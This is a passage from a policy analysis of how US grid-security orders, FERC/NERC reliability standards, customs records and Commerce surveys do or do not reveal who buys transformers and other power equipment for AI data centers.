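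The anti-evasion clause bars any transaction that evades the order or is meant to, as well as attempts and conspiracies. It would presumably cover someone who relabels a Chinese transformer in a third country or buys it through a shell company. It wouldn't cover a developer who conceals that a Korean transformer is going to an AI site, because the order has no rule about AI sites.

### DOE's questions and the missing rule

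The order gave DOE 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish rules "as needed". DOE began with a request for information on September 9, held a webinar on it a week later, and took comments until October 9. McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026) sorts the request's questions into eight topics, from the scope of the order to the cost of compliance.

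The question most relevant to tracking is D-1, which concerns equipment already on the grid. Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), by the consultant Patrick Miller, summarizes it. DOE asks which of these details owners keep about each item:

- manufacturer and country of manufacture
- firmware version
- ways of reaching the equipment remotely
- whether the vendor still supports it
- how long a replacement would take

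DOE also asks which details are commonly missing and how to estimate or check an item's origin and risk without them. Three more questions cover measures short of removal, the studies DOE should require before ordering a disconnection, and ways to verify that safeguards keep working.

In D-1, DOE asks what kinds of records exist, so an owner can answer without handing over any of them. The details are those a security officer would want. Miller's summary includes the maker but has no field for the final user, the purpose of the site or the date of first power. DOE comes closer to covering the user elsewhere in the request, where it asks how to judge "system criticality" and the consequences of a failure. How much a transformer matters depends on what would lose power if it failed, so a rule based on criticality might end up requiring information about the customer.

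DOE invited comments from a long list of groups, including utilities, manufacturers, investors, insurers and labor unions. Data center operators don't appear by name in either Ampyx Cyber's or McGuireWoods' account of that list. Cloud companies do appear, but as suppliers of digital services to the grid.

Published coverage of the response is limited. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reported in early November that stakeholders supported the aim of securing the grid but objected to restrictions based on geography. The main trade groups had commented earlier, when Trump signed the order. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, promised to work with DOE to keep electricity reliable and affordable. Bartol called the order "an update and expansion" of the 2020 one and warned of confusion in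 the market. None of this coverage quotes a comment filed by a data center company. The closest substitute is advice from law firms with data center clients. These firms mostly worry about delays to the substations and power lines that new campuses need.

As of December 5, 2026, DOE had neither proposed nor published the rule. The deadline was 19 days away, which left too little time for a proposal, another 30-day comment period and a final rule. DOE could meet the deadline only by issuing a final or interim rule without proposing it first, or by publishing a proposal and treating that as sufficient. DOE missed the equivalent deadline in 2020.

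### Five purchases for one AI site

Suppose a developer builds a 1,000 MW AI campus on a 345 kV line, with a substation that lowers the voltage to 34.5 kV. The developer begins all its purchases after August 26, 2026. The small transformer, generator and battery-backed power supply come from Chinese factories.

| Purchase | Foreign-produced? | In the bulk-power system? | Excluded for broader uses? | Could DOE block it? |
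|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made 345 kV transformer | Yes | Probably; unsettled | Probably not | Yes, if it is in scope and DOE finds a risk |
| Korean-made 345 kV transformer | Yes | Probably; unsettled | Probably not | Only with a link to a Covered Foreign Entity |
| US-made 345 kV transformer | No; unsettled if only assembled in the US | Probably; unsettled | Probably not | No, on a plain reading |
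| Small transformer inside the site | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| Backup generator with battery-backed supply | Yes | Generator: probably not. Supply: unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The same question of scope applies to all three large transformers. Substation transformers are on the order's equipment list, and the line's voltage is far above 69 kV. But the list covers only items used in the bulk-power system's own substations, control rooms and power stations, and the order excludes local distribution. If the substation sits at the end of a line that serves only the campus, the transmission network could operate without it, so it isn't obviously "necessary for operating" that network. If the line continues through the substation to other customers, the case for coverage is stronger, at least for the circuit breakers that carry power onward to them.

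Informed commentators tend to think the order covers the transformers. Boucher's first reading was that it stops at the substation transformer and excludes the equipment beyond it. Phillips, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Executive Order Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*, think the order may cover upgrades to transmission facilities that serve large loads. That would include work on the utility's side of the connection, such as installing a new transformer between two transmission voltages.

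DOE could still decide otherwise. In July 2020 it asked only about transformers with a low-voltage side of at least 69 kV, and the same test today would exclude all three large transformers in the example. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it is unclear whether the order's 69 kV threshold applies to anything except lines. The firm expects some projects to need a facility-by-facility analysis.

If the substation is in scope, the Chinese transformer meets the supplier half of the test, and the developer would face a ban if there were also a finding of risk.

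The Korean transformer is also foreign-produced, a term that covers any article "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States". But South Korea isn't on the arms list, so DOE could block the purchase only if the maker had ties to a Covered Foreign Entity, or if such an entity had supplied a critical component, software or service. That could happen fairly often. Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026) warn in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* that transformers and inverters from allied countries often contain Chinese parts. The order doesn't define "critical", so it isn't yet clear whether a cooling fan's controller would count.

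A transformer made in the United States is outside the prohibition, even if a Chinese company owns the factory. Read literally, the definition of "foreign-produced" exempts any transformer whose final assembly is in the United States. A plant in Texas could put Chinese coils and controls into a tank and sell a transformer that isn't foreign-produced. It is hard to believe anyone intended this. The anti-evasion clause might apply to an assembly line set up to avoid the ban, and DOE might treat the imported controls as a separate purchase, because "intelligent electronic devices" are on the equipment list. Ampyx Cyber names the definition as one of the most consequential matters in the September request, so the rule may close the gap.

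The small transformer is the clearest example of equipment outside the order. It takes in 34.5 kV, sits beside a building and has no part in running the transmission network. The exclusion for local distribution fits it reasonably well, although "local distribution" usually means a utility's network and the cables feeding these transformers belong to the campus. The exclusion for broader uses also supports leaving it out, because factories, hospitals and office parks buy much the same product. The order therefore does not cover the several hundred small transformers that a gigawatt site needs, even if all of them are Chinese.

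It is harder to tell whether the order covers a data center's backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies. "Backup generators" are on the list, as in 2020, but a generator beside a data hall isn't in any of the places the list covers. The list also includes uninterruptible power supplies "supporting critical infrastructure". Any such supply in a grid control room already supports critical infrastructure, so the phrase seems to add nothing unless it extends to other places. Those could include data centers, since the government counts information technology as a critical sector. McGuireWoods takes the narrower view that such systems count only to the extent that they are part of the bulk-power system or used in it.

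The 2026 order's reach is less clear because its exclusion replaces "and" with "or". The 2020 order excluded items that were off its list *and* had broader uses, so broader uses alone did not exclude a listed item. The 2026 order excludes items that are off its list *or* have broader uses unrelated to its security concerns. This suggests that it excludes backup generators, since hotels and hospitals buy them too. DOE could reply that powering AI is among the security concerns in the order's first section. The order probably excludes the generator, and its coverage of the battery-backed supply is uncertain, but a one-sentence rule could settle both.

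The order itself does not require anyone to report any of the five purchases. DOE would learn of one if the buyer sought a license or negotiated safeguards, or if DOE used its IEEPA powers to demand records.

The government may regulate the equipment inside data centers separately. Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (August 2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was working on a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which move data over fiber inside data centers. Aaj News' *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices*, which carried the same story, adds that the Commerce Department had shelved a restriction on Chinese data center equipment after the trade war eased in October 2025. The transceiver ban would exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, so it too would depend on who makes a product.

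### Country or function?

Derentz and colleagues make the case for the order. Derentz calls the President's assessment "directionally right" and sees the grid as a weak point that China could exploit to put pressure on US policy. Derentz's colleague Willey thinks the order's wide scope reflects real uncertainty about where the weaknesses are, and singles out the electronics that manage large batteries because someone could manipulate them remotely.

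There is a decent case for considering which country equipment comes from, because testing a device shows what it does today, and its maker can change that with a later software update. If the maker answers to a hostile government, a clean test gives little assurance. Country matters even more clearly for supply disruption, since a government can withhold only transformers made in factories it controls.

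Trabish reports the objection that rules based on geography instead of "function and capability" miss the real risk and threaten investment. An inverter from a friendly country, for instance, may have a remote connection that an attacker could use. One person interviewed by Deseret News (2026) favored a "surgical" rule aimed at the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries, and thought it wouldn't raise electricity rates. The FCC has already taken a partly similar approach. Its August restriction on foreign inverters covers only those that interact with the grid and can communicate remotely, according to a companion alert from Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

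The worry about investment is credible. Derentz and colleagues cite waits of up to 210 weeks for large power transformers in 2024, and only one American company makes the special steel that most of the cores need. Boucher reports that imports of Chinese transformers have quadrupled since 2023, in step with demand from data centers. Part of the burden of a strict ban would therefore fall on the AI sites whose importance Trump cites as a reason for the order.

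The order requires the Secretary to find a risk as well as a geographic link, so DOE could write a rule that gives remote access much more weight than nationality. That would answer most of the objection about back doors but do little about supply. It would also exclude many ordinary transformers from DOE's scrutiny, because they have far less to hack than inverters do. DOE would therefore probably learn less about who is buying transformers for AI if it fitted the rule more closely to the cyber threat.

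## What do FERC and NERC make utilities check and report?

FERC and NERC make utilities check the cybersecurity of the control systems they buy, under a standard called CIP-013. The standard doesn't cover a transformer's core and coils, and utilities keep most of the resulting paperwork themselves. NERC can also require the industry to answer questions, and in July 2020 it asked about the kind of equipment that Trump's first order had targeted. Data centers are still outside this system, but in November 2026 NERC sent FERC a proposal for reliability rules on large computing sites.

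### How a reliability standard is made

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC, a federal agency, can order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, but it doesn't write the text itself. NERC's drafters publish a version, take comments and put it to an industry vote, often more than once. A new cybersecurity standard usually takes a full year and four ballots, according to Energy Central's *FERC orders major changes in CIP-013*. NERC's board then sends the standard to FERC. Once FERC approves it, the standard is binding, and either body can enforce it.

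The standards apply only to registered entities, the companies NERC has listed as owners, operators or users of the bulk-power system. NERC registers each company for particular functions, such as owning transmission lines, and each standard specifies the functions it applies to. A company can use as much electricity as a city and have no duties under the standards, because NERC has no category for it.

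### From Order 829 to CIP-013

In July 2016, FERC's Order 829 gave NERC a year to write a standard on supply-chain risks to grid control systems. NERC submitted the standard, CIP-013-1 ("CIP" stands for critical infrastructure protection), in September 2017. FERC approved it in October 2018 in Order 850, along with changes to two older standards. Inside Privacy's *FERC Approves New Cybersecurity Standards for Supply Chain Risk Management* reported that utilities had 18 months to prepare. The pandemic then delayed the start from July to October 1, 2020, more than four years after Order 829.

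The first version of CIP-013 left out firewalls, login servers and other systems that control electronic access. The Congressional Research Service noted that FERC's 2018 order gave NERC 24 months from the order's effective date to add them. The current version, CIP-013-2, covers them and the systems that control physical access.

### What a utility does when it buys a control system

Suppose a utility is replacing the control computers in an important substation.

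1. It sorts the system by the harm that its loss or misuse could do to the grid. A separate standard, CIP-002, sets three categories: high, medium and low impact. CIP-013 applies to the high and medium ones.
2. While planning the purchase, it assesses the cybersecurity risks of the vendor's products, and of switching from one vendor to another.
3. During procurement, it follows a written process for settling six matters with the vendor. The vendor should report security incidents, help respond to them, say when one of its employees should lose access, and disclose known flaws. The two companies also agree on how to check that software is genuine and how to control remote access.
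4. Before installing software, it verifies that the software came from the real source and that nobody has altered it (CIP-010-4).
5. Once the system is running, it must be able to see when a vendor is connected remotely and to cut the connection (CIP-005-7).
6. At least once every 15 months, a senior manager reviews and approves the whole plan.

CIP-013 doesn't ban any vendor or country. A utility could assess a Chinese supplier, write down the risk and buy from it anyway. However, *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC wrote with its six regional bodies and filed with FERC, says a utility would be expected to consider a known risk. The standard requires a utility to have a process for raising the six matters with its vendor, but the vendor doesn't have to agree to them, and the two companies decide the final wording of the contract.

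The utility keeps the plan and the evidence that it followed the plan, and auditors may inspect both. It doesn't send the government a list of what it bought. The auditors assess the quality of the plans, and in 2023 FERC's staff reported several gaps in those they had seen.

### Why the steel and copper are outside

NERC's cybersecurity standards protect programmable electronic devices whose failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. A transformer's core, coils, tank and oil aren't programmable. A digital controller that adjusts the transformer's voltage might qualify if the substation is important enough. So would many protective relays, the devices that tell circuit breakers to open during a fault.

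A monitor that only sends readings about the transformer's oil is a harder case, because the grid could usually run for more than 15 minutes without it. The Wall Street Journal identified such a monitor as the suspected part in the Chinese transformer that went to Sandia. If a registered utility had bought that transformer, CIP-013 might not have required the utility to assess the one component that apparently worried federal officials.

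The boundary follows from what FERC asked for in 2016. FERC (2025) lists four aims for the supply-chain standards: verify that software is genuine, control vendors' remote access, consider risk when planning systems, and guard against dangerous vendors. These aims all concern tampering or poor security rather than a cutoff of supply, which is the main worry about the heavy parts of a transformer.

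The equipment's size makes no difference either. A utility could buy a 300 MVA transformer with no covered electronics and create no CIP-013 record, while a small relay might require a full assessment. That assessment would record the relay's vendor but not whether the substation feeds a town or an AI campus.

Low-impact systems have lighter rules. In 2023 FERC approved CIP-003-9, which adds controls on vendors' remote access to these systems. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) says this extends the remote-access rules to every bulk electric facility in the continental United States. CIP-003-9 doesn't extend the purchase assessment to low-impact systems.

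### The revision due in March 2027

A risk assessment can go out of date while equipment is on order or in storage. The supplier might change owners, or researchers might find a flaw in its software. Under the current rule, a utility does not have to reassess the risk before installation, no matter how long ago it bought the equipment.

FERC proposed to fix this in September 2024 and issued its final decision, Order 912, a year later. The order requires NERC to set a maximum time between a utility's first assessment of equipment and its installation. If that time passes before the equipment is installed, the utility must assess it again. Utilities must also recheck vendors periodically during a contract, and document and track the risks they find. The rules will also cover "protected cyber assets", which are less critical devices on the same network as a covered system.

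Most commenters wanted utilities to decide for themselves when to reassess. Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the world's largest data center operators, argued that events such as a change in a supplier's ownership should prompt a new review, and that rigid timetables could miss sudden changes in risk. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, thought reassessing more than once every 36 months would be too burdensome if nothing about the vendor had changed. FERC kept a maximum time between reassessments but let NERC set its length, and said utilities could still add their own triggers.

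FERC dropped a more ambitious plan to make utilities check that their vendors' information was complete and accurate. AWS supported the requirement, provided that utilities could rely on existing third-party certificates. Publicly owned utilities objected that they have limited power over vendors and couldn't easily prove to an auditor that they had checked enough. After a workshop in March 2025, FERC made the checks voluntary. Several participants preferred a shared library of vendor information, which would save hundreds of utilities from asking the same questions. It would be the nearest thing to a central database in this field, but it would contain information about sellers rather than buyers.

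NERC has until March 18, 2027, to submit the new standards. It has drafted CIP-013-4, which widens the scope and tightens the schedule for reassessment, according to Fortress Information Security's *NERC CIP-013-4 and the Next Wave of Supply Chain Risk*. If approval and preparation take as long as they did for the first version, utilities won't have to comply until about 2030.

Another set of changes will take effect sooner, on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 revised CIP standards that accommodate virtual machines, software that lets one physical computer act as several. The revisions update the cybersecurity rules for newer computing systems but don't make them rules about transformers.

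### The inquiry into Chinese telecommunications equipment

FERC has also considered rules aimed at particular companies. In September 2020 it opened an inquiry into grid operators' use of equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese makers of communications and surveillance gear. FERC asked how common the equipment was, what risks it posed and whether existing standards were enough.

The equipment is hard to find because one company's chip can be inside another company's product. That July, FERC (2020) had published a paper with NERC on how to identify the maker of a network interface controller, the part that connects a device to a network, without disturbing the device. NERC cautioned that finding a suspect maker's part doesn't show that anyone is using it maliciously.

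In *Comments of the American Public Power Association*, the utility trade groups APPA, LPPC, NRECA and UTC told FERC that no utility had the expertise to investigate foreign ownership for all its equipment and components on its own. They said that much of the suspect equipment might belong to telephone companies, and that testing a device could void its warranty. The groups opposed new standards and asked the government for better intelligence. NERC asked FERC to wait until it had studied the supply-chain standards, which had only just taken effect.

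FERC closed the inquiry in Order 912, five years after opening it. The order tightened the general rules but didn't single out any of the five companies.

### What NERC asked in private

NERC issues three levels of alert when it can't wait years for a standard. A Level 1 alert gives information and requires no response. A Level 2 alert recommends steps, and a Level 3 alert, which NERC's board must approve, lists steps NERC considers essential. Companies that receive a Level 2 or 3 alert must report what they are doing about it, but the alert itself doesn't require them to take the steps.

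NERC has described three Level 2 alerts on supply chains, none of which it made public:

- In October 2017 it warned about antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because antivirus programs have deep access to the computers they protect.
- In July 2019 it asked registered entities about equipment from certain Chinese telecommunications companies.
- In July 2020 it required them to report on equipment that EO 13920 banned, in NERC's words. DOE hadn't banned any specific equipment by then, so the alert presumably meant the kinds of equipment and suppliers that the order described.

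NERC collected the answers to the 2019 and 2020 alerts and summarized them in reports to FERC. For the 2019 alert, it published a one-sentence result, reporting "minimal exposure" to products sold under the Chinese companies' brands and somewhat more use of Chinese drones for maintenance. The survey could have missed Chinese parts in products sold under other brands.

NERC's public account of the 2020 alert is only a few lines long and includes no results. The four trade groups thought the responses were probably the most comprehensive source on the use of the suspect Chinese companies' equipment. The responses may be the best national survey of foreign grid equipment from that period, but the published record doesn't show whether utilities listed individual transformers or just described their exposure. The survey also couldn't have covered a data center's own transformers unless a registered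 company owned them.

The 2020 alert does show that NERC can question the whole industry quickly. NERC issued it on July 8, about ten weeks after Trump signed EO 13920. DOE's request for information, issued the same day, was voluntary.

### Alerts about data centers

NERC is interested in data centers for a different reason, which is that their demand can change suddenly. When the grid's voltage dips, a data center's protective equipment may switch the computers to batteries or generators. If many sites do this at once, thousands of megawatts of demand disappear within seconds, leaving the grid with too much generation. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that data centers in Northern Virginia dropped 3,800 megawatts of demand this way on July 22, 2026, the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator. AI training can also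 make a site's demand rise and fall sharply, which may set off oscillations on the grid.

In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert about large loads. Many of the companies that answered had no specific procedures for handling such loads, according to the NERC report quoted in E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of 'significant risks' to grid*. NERC's board then voted for a Level 3 alert, which was issued publicly on May 4, 2026. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for the companies that plan, own and run the transmission grid, and 33 questions they had to answer by August 3.

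The first action tells grid planners to collect detailed information about each computing site:

- its expected power use in each season, and its plans for growth
- the share of power that goes to computers, as opposed to cooling and other equipment
- how fast its demand can rise or fall
- its protective devices and on-site generation
- what it will be used for, such as ordinary computing, AI training, AI inference (running a finished model) or cryptocurrency mining

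The transformer rules do not cover how a site is used. NERC wants this information for an engineering reason, since an AI training site can behave differently on the grid from a site that stores files. If a site has several uses, the planner may ask for the percentage of each. Under the third action, a major change of use, such as converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training, should lead to a new reliability study.

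The fourth action would add some of the equipment details. Transmission owners should test a site's transformers and breakers, agree on a checklist with the customer before switching on the power, and make sure afterward that everyone has the same as-built diagrams and ratings. A utility that followed all this would know a site's location, purpose and transformer ratings, and when it first received power. It wouldn't necessarily know who made the transformers or which AI company was renting the computers.

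NERC wouldn't know most of it either. It asks 33 questions, mainly about how much work the actions would take and whether a company already does them. The choices for a typical question are "yes", "no, but we plan to" and "no". A utility with ten AI campuses could give the same answers as one with none. FERC receives only an anonymized summary. Companies had to answer, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the actions, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) points out.

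### Registering the largest computing sites

The alerts went to utilities and grid operators because data centers aren't registered. NERC proposed to change this on April 1, 2026, with a new category, the "computational load entity". On August 19, in response to comments, NERC (2026) replaced it with separate categories for the owners and operators of computing sites. It also raised the thresholds, which *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) compares with the one already used in Texas.

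| Rule | Minimum load | Minimum voltage | Sites covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's April proposal | 20 MW | 60 kV | Those with at least 1 MW of computing |
| NERC's August proposal | 50 MW | 100 kV | Those that mainly house computing |
| Texas large-load rule, since 2025 | 75 MW | None | Any large user, including factories |

At the earlier estimate of 130 MW per 100,000 H100s, a 50 MW site could run about 38,000 of these chips. NERC expects US data centers to draw 79,502 MW by the end of 2027. The August thresholds would cover 86% of that, compared with 80% if the minimum were 75 MW. NERC combined answers to its large-load alerts with a commercial data set from Aterio to produce these figures, so it evidently couldn't get complete data from utilities alone.

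The definition covers AI training, cloud services and cryptocurrency mining, so registration alone wouldn't show that a site was for AI. It also requires a connection to the bulk power system, so a campus that ran entirely on its own gas turbines wouldn't be covered. Neither would a company that spread its chips across several 45 MW sites. The company renting the computers wouldn't have to register either, unless it owned or operated the site.

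Registered owners and operators would have to follow three new standards. NERC (2026) lists their subjects:

- CLO-001-1 covers connection to the grid, engineering studies and the data needed to model a site.
- CLO-002-1 covers operating data and communications.
- CLO-003-1 covers protective equipment and the recording of disturbances.

CLO-001-1 matters most for finding AI sites, because developers have to deal with the utility well before a site can draw power. E&E News reported that the standards were expected to resemble the May alert. If they made the alert's question about a site's use compulsory, a grid planner could learn that a site was for AI training while its transformers were still on order.

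The computational-load standards have moved much faster than the supply-chain rules did. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first standards by December 31 and said it expected the registration rules by the same date (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*; Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In August, Brinckman had estimated that FERC would approve the rules in the first quarter of 2027. NERC must also send FERC a plan for further standards by March 1.

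Data center companies have reasons to resist. In April, Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* warned them about the compliance burden and a "substantial" risk of enforcement by FERC, and urged them to take part in writing the rules. The higher thresholds in August addressed part of that concern by excluding smaller sites. Companies also might not want to tell a utility how much of a campus is for training, since competitors could learn a lot from that information. NERC's procedures protect confidential information, which helps with that objection but would also keep the answers from the public.

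Registration wouldn't make data centers follow CIP-013. That standard applies to other categories of company, and none of the three new standards deals with supply chains. The owner of a registered AI campus might have to tell its utility how the site will behave during a voltage dip, but NERC's standards wouldn't require it to tell anyone where it bought the transformers.

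## What do customs records and federal industry surveys show about buyers?

Customs officials learn who made an imported transformer and usually which company bought it, but nobody has to tell them what it will power. In 2020 the Commerce Department required the transformer industry to name its largest customers, but it ran that survey only once and has to keep the answers confidential. The 2026 programs for expanding American production and the new restriction on foreign inverters deal mainly with manufacturers.

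### One transformer from Korea

Suppose the Korean 345 kV transformer from the earlier example is rated at 300 MVA, and the developer of the AI campus orders it through the maker's American subsidiary.

The importer of record is the company responsible to customs for a shipment, and it can be the owner, the purchaser or a customs broker. Here it would probably be the subsidiary, since makers of large transformers often agree to deliver them to the site. The importer files an entry with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and pays any duty. The entry lists the tariff code, the number of units, their value, the country of origin and a code identifying the manufacturer. It also names the "ultimate consignee", generally the party in the United States to whom the overseas seller sold the goods. If the subsidiary bought the transformer from its parent and resold it, it could be both importer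 and consignee, and the entry might not name the developer.

Goods arriving by sea also need an advance security filing, which is more useful for finding the buyer. The filing must name the last known company that bought or agreed to buy the goods, and the first party due to receive them after customs release. A developer that had already signed a contract should therefore appear, though perhaps under the name of a project company outsiders wouldn't recognize. Congress restricted the use of these filings to cargo security and smuggling, so officials couldn't simply search them for AI sites.

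The tariff code gives only a rough idea of a transformer's size. *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2020) lists the codes, which sort liquid-filled transformers by capacity. The top bands are 2.5 to 10 MVA, 10 to 60, 60 to 100, and over 100, so a 300 MVA transformer has the same code as a 101 MVA one. The small units beside a data center's buildings fall in or just below the 2.5 to 10 MVA band. The codes don't depend on voltage, so they can't show whether a transformer meets DOE's 2020 test of a low side of at least 69 kV.

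The country of origin has a similar weakness because it doesn't show who owns the factory. A transformer from a Chinese-owned factory in Mexico normally enters as Mexican, although EO 14421 appears to cover it because of that ownership. An official who could see the manufacturer's code could look up the owner, but someone reading the published statistics couldn't.

CBP has little reason to follow the transformer once it has released the shipment and settled the duty. The developer can store it, sell it or send it to another campus without telling customs, and nobody reports when it first carries power. However, importers must keep their records, generally for five years, and CBP can demand them. The purchase contract would normally state the exact rating, both voltages and the delivery site. The government could therefore fill in much of the end-use record for an individual transformer, but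 only if something else had already made that transformer suspicious.

### Who can see the records

CBP sees the full entry, and other agencies can get data on goods they regulate. Confidentiality laws stop officials from publishing what a particular company imported. The Census Bureau publishes monthly statistics on the number and value of transformers by tariff code, country and customs district.

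A large campus could cause a visible increase in those monthly statistics. In 2019 the United States imported 617 transformers of more than 100 MVA, about 51 a month. South Korea supplied 67 of them, or between five and six a month. If five more Korean units for a gigawatt campus had arrived in one month, they would have nearly doubled that month's expected Korean total. Wasil and colleagues proposed analyzing customs data to find this kind of surge. But a utility rebuilding a few substations would cause the same increase, and the statistics don't include buyers' names.

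Ship manifests, which CBP makes available to trade-data firms such as Panjiva, do name companies. They typically list the shipper, the consignee, a short description and the weight, which gives some idea of a transformer's size. But a company can ask CBP to hide its name for two years, and can renew the request. Truck and rail manifests aren't public in the same way, and many of the transformers from Mexico presumably crossed by land. Mexico was the largest source in 2019, supplying 202 of the 617.

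A transformer built in the United States creates no import entry, although its core and steel may. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 137 American-made units above 100 MVA in 2019, compared with 617 imports. But imports supplied only about a fifth of the market for liquid-filled transformers of up to 10 MVA. That class includes the units on neighborhood utility poles, so imports' share of data center purchases may have been different. Still, customs records would probably have missed most of the hundreds of small transformers that a data center campus needs.

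Tariff codes can also be too broad for the government's own purposes. Voltage regulators, which keep the voltage on distribution lines steady, share a code with many unrelated products, so Commerce couldn't calculate imports' share of the market. Identifying power equipment bought for AI would be harder still, because no transformer code depends on how the buyer uses the electricity.

### A survey that companies had to answer

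On May 11, 2020, ten days after Trump signed the first grid order, Commerce opened an investigation into imports of transformers and their cores. The department acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the Commerce Secretary examine whether imports threaten national security. Members of Congress, transformer makers and a producer of electrical steel had asked for action. The main concern was the survival of AK Steel, the only American maker of the electrical steel used in most transformer cores.

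Commerce needed details that companies don't publish. The Census Bureau, though part of the same department, can't legally share an individual company's data for such a purpose, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Supporting Statement* (2020) explains. Commerce therefore sent out its own survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry toward the needs of national defense.

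Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports, records and sworn testimony from anyone if it needs them to carry out the act. Companies had 21 days to answer this survey, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Section 232 Investigation on the Effect of Imports of Laminations*. Those that refused faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In 2024 Commerce proposed using the same law to collect reports from AI developers.

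The government has conducted more than 60 such industry assessments since 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet. The fact sheet describes this one as a survey of "the U.S. titanium sponge industry", evidently because someone reused text from an earlier investigation.

Commerce planned to survey 200 organizations and expected each to spend about ten hours on the form. It estimated the government's cost at $344,528. In the end it surveyed 87 companies or divisions, and most of the major ones answered. They included 36 companies that made transformers in the United States, seven of which made units above 100 MVA. The department finished its report on October 15, about five months after opening the investigation.

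### What the survey asked about customers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's form *Section 232 Investigation into Imports of Electrical Steel and Transformer-Related Products* (2020) asked each company to name its ten largest customers for each product from 2015 to 2019. For each customer, the company gave the country of destination, the volume and value of each year's shipments, and whether the two companies were related.

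Another column was for the product's "primary end use", but the only options were types of transformer, voltage regulators and "other", none of which would show whether equipment was bought for AI. Those options suit a steelmaker, whose steel ends up in a transformer. If the same menu applied to finished transformers, their makers had no useful answer to give.

A page on critical infrastructure came closer to identifying the final user. It asked which of 16 sectors, including information technology, the company supplied, and for its main product and "primary customer" in each. A transformer maker that sold directly to cloud companies could have given Commerce the name of the biggest one, but it wouldn't have had to name the others or say where any of the transformers went. If a utility had bought the transformers for a data center, the maker might reasonably have listed the utility under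 energy.

The form submitted for approval in May 2020 also put all liquid-filled transformers over 10 MVA in one category. The final report separates those above 100 MVA, so Commerce presumably changed the form or asked for more detail. Even with that detail, a five-year list of top customers doesn't identify individual transformers.

The survey could also miss direct sales from abroad. It went to companies with facilities in the United States, including factories, importers and distributors. A foreign manufacturer with no American office could sell directly to an American developer without either of them receiving the survey.

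The table compares these records with the seven fields of the end-use record. The customs column includes the advance security filing for sea cargo, but not the contracts that CBP could demand later.

| Field | Customs filings | Commerce's 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Size band; no voltages required | Size category |
| Maker | Yes, with country of origin | Yes, for surveyed manufacturers |
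| Buyer | Usually, by sea; otherwise perhaps only a subsidiary | Ten largest customers per product |
| Final user | Only if it is also the buyer or consignee | Only if it is a named customer |
| Site | First delivery address, by sea | Country only |
| Purpose | No | Broad sector, for one main customer in each |
| Date of first power | No; arrival date only | No; yearly totals only |

The survey collected more information about buyers and purpose than the customs entry does, but it couldn't serve as a tracking system without changes. It covered five years of past sales, and the U.S. Department of Commerce called it "a one-time only request". To identify an AI site before it opened, Commerce would need to ask about orders as companies placed them.

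Section 705 also bars the government from publishing a company's information unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. Commerce promised to share survey answers outside government only as totals, and the public version of its report has long redactions where company names and sourcing decisions had been. The promise covered only "non-government" bodies, so an official in another department might get access to the answers, but a researcher or a foreign government checking an AI agreement would see only totals.

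### What Commerce found, and what happened next

The U.S. Department of Commerce calculated that imports supplied just over 82% of the 750 transformers above 100 MVA that the country used in 2019. The remaining American factories were running at less than 40% of capacity, and none of their owners bought cores or core parts from American suppliers.

The Secretary, Wilbur Ross, found that imports of these large transformers, and of cores and the steel sheets that make them up, threatened to impair national security. He made no such finding about smaller transformers, because domestic production was sufficient. Commerce offered seven options:

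- negotiate with Canada and Mexico
- impose tariffs or quotas
- subsidize production
- require American content in transformers
- stockpile electrical steel
- reclassify cores as steel for tariff purposes
- set up a working group

None of them would have required buyers to report anything, which isn't surprising, since the investigation was about whether American factories could survive and looked at customers as a source of demand. The report's examples of large commercial users of transformers are hospitals, hotels, office buildings and airports.

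Many companies opposed tariffs. Mexico's government pointed out that 18 transformer manufacturers had filed comments against the investigation and only two in favor, and that no electric company had supported it. The manufacturers objected that a tariff on cores would raise costs at American transformer plants, while foreign rivals could avoid it by sending finished transformers instead.

President Trump had 90 days after receiving the report to decide whether he agreed with it and what to do. He had agreed in November 2020 to exempt Mexico from any measures, but he took no action by the deadline, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Releases Electrical Transformers Section 232 National Security Report* (2021). The public didn't see the report until July 2021, and the Federal Register (2021) printed it that November.

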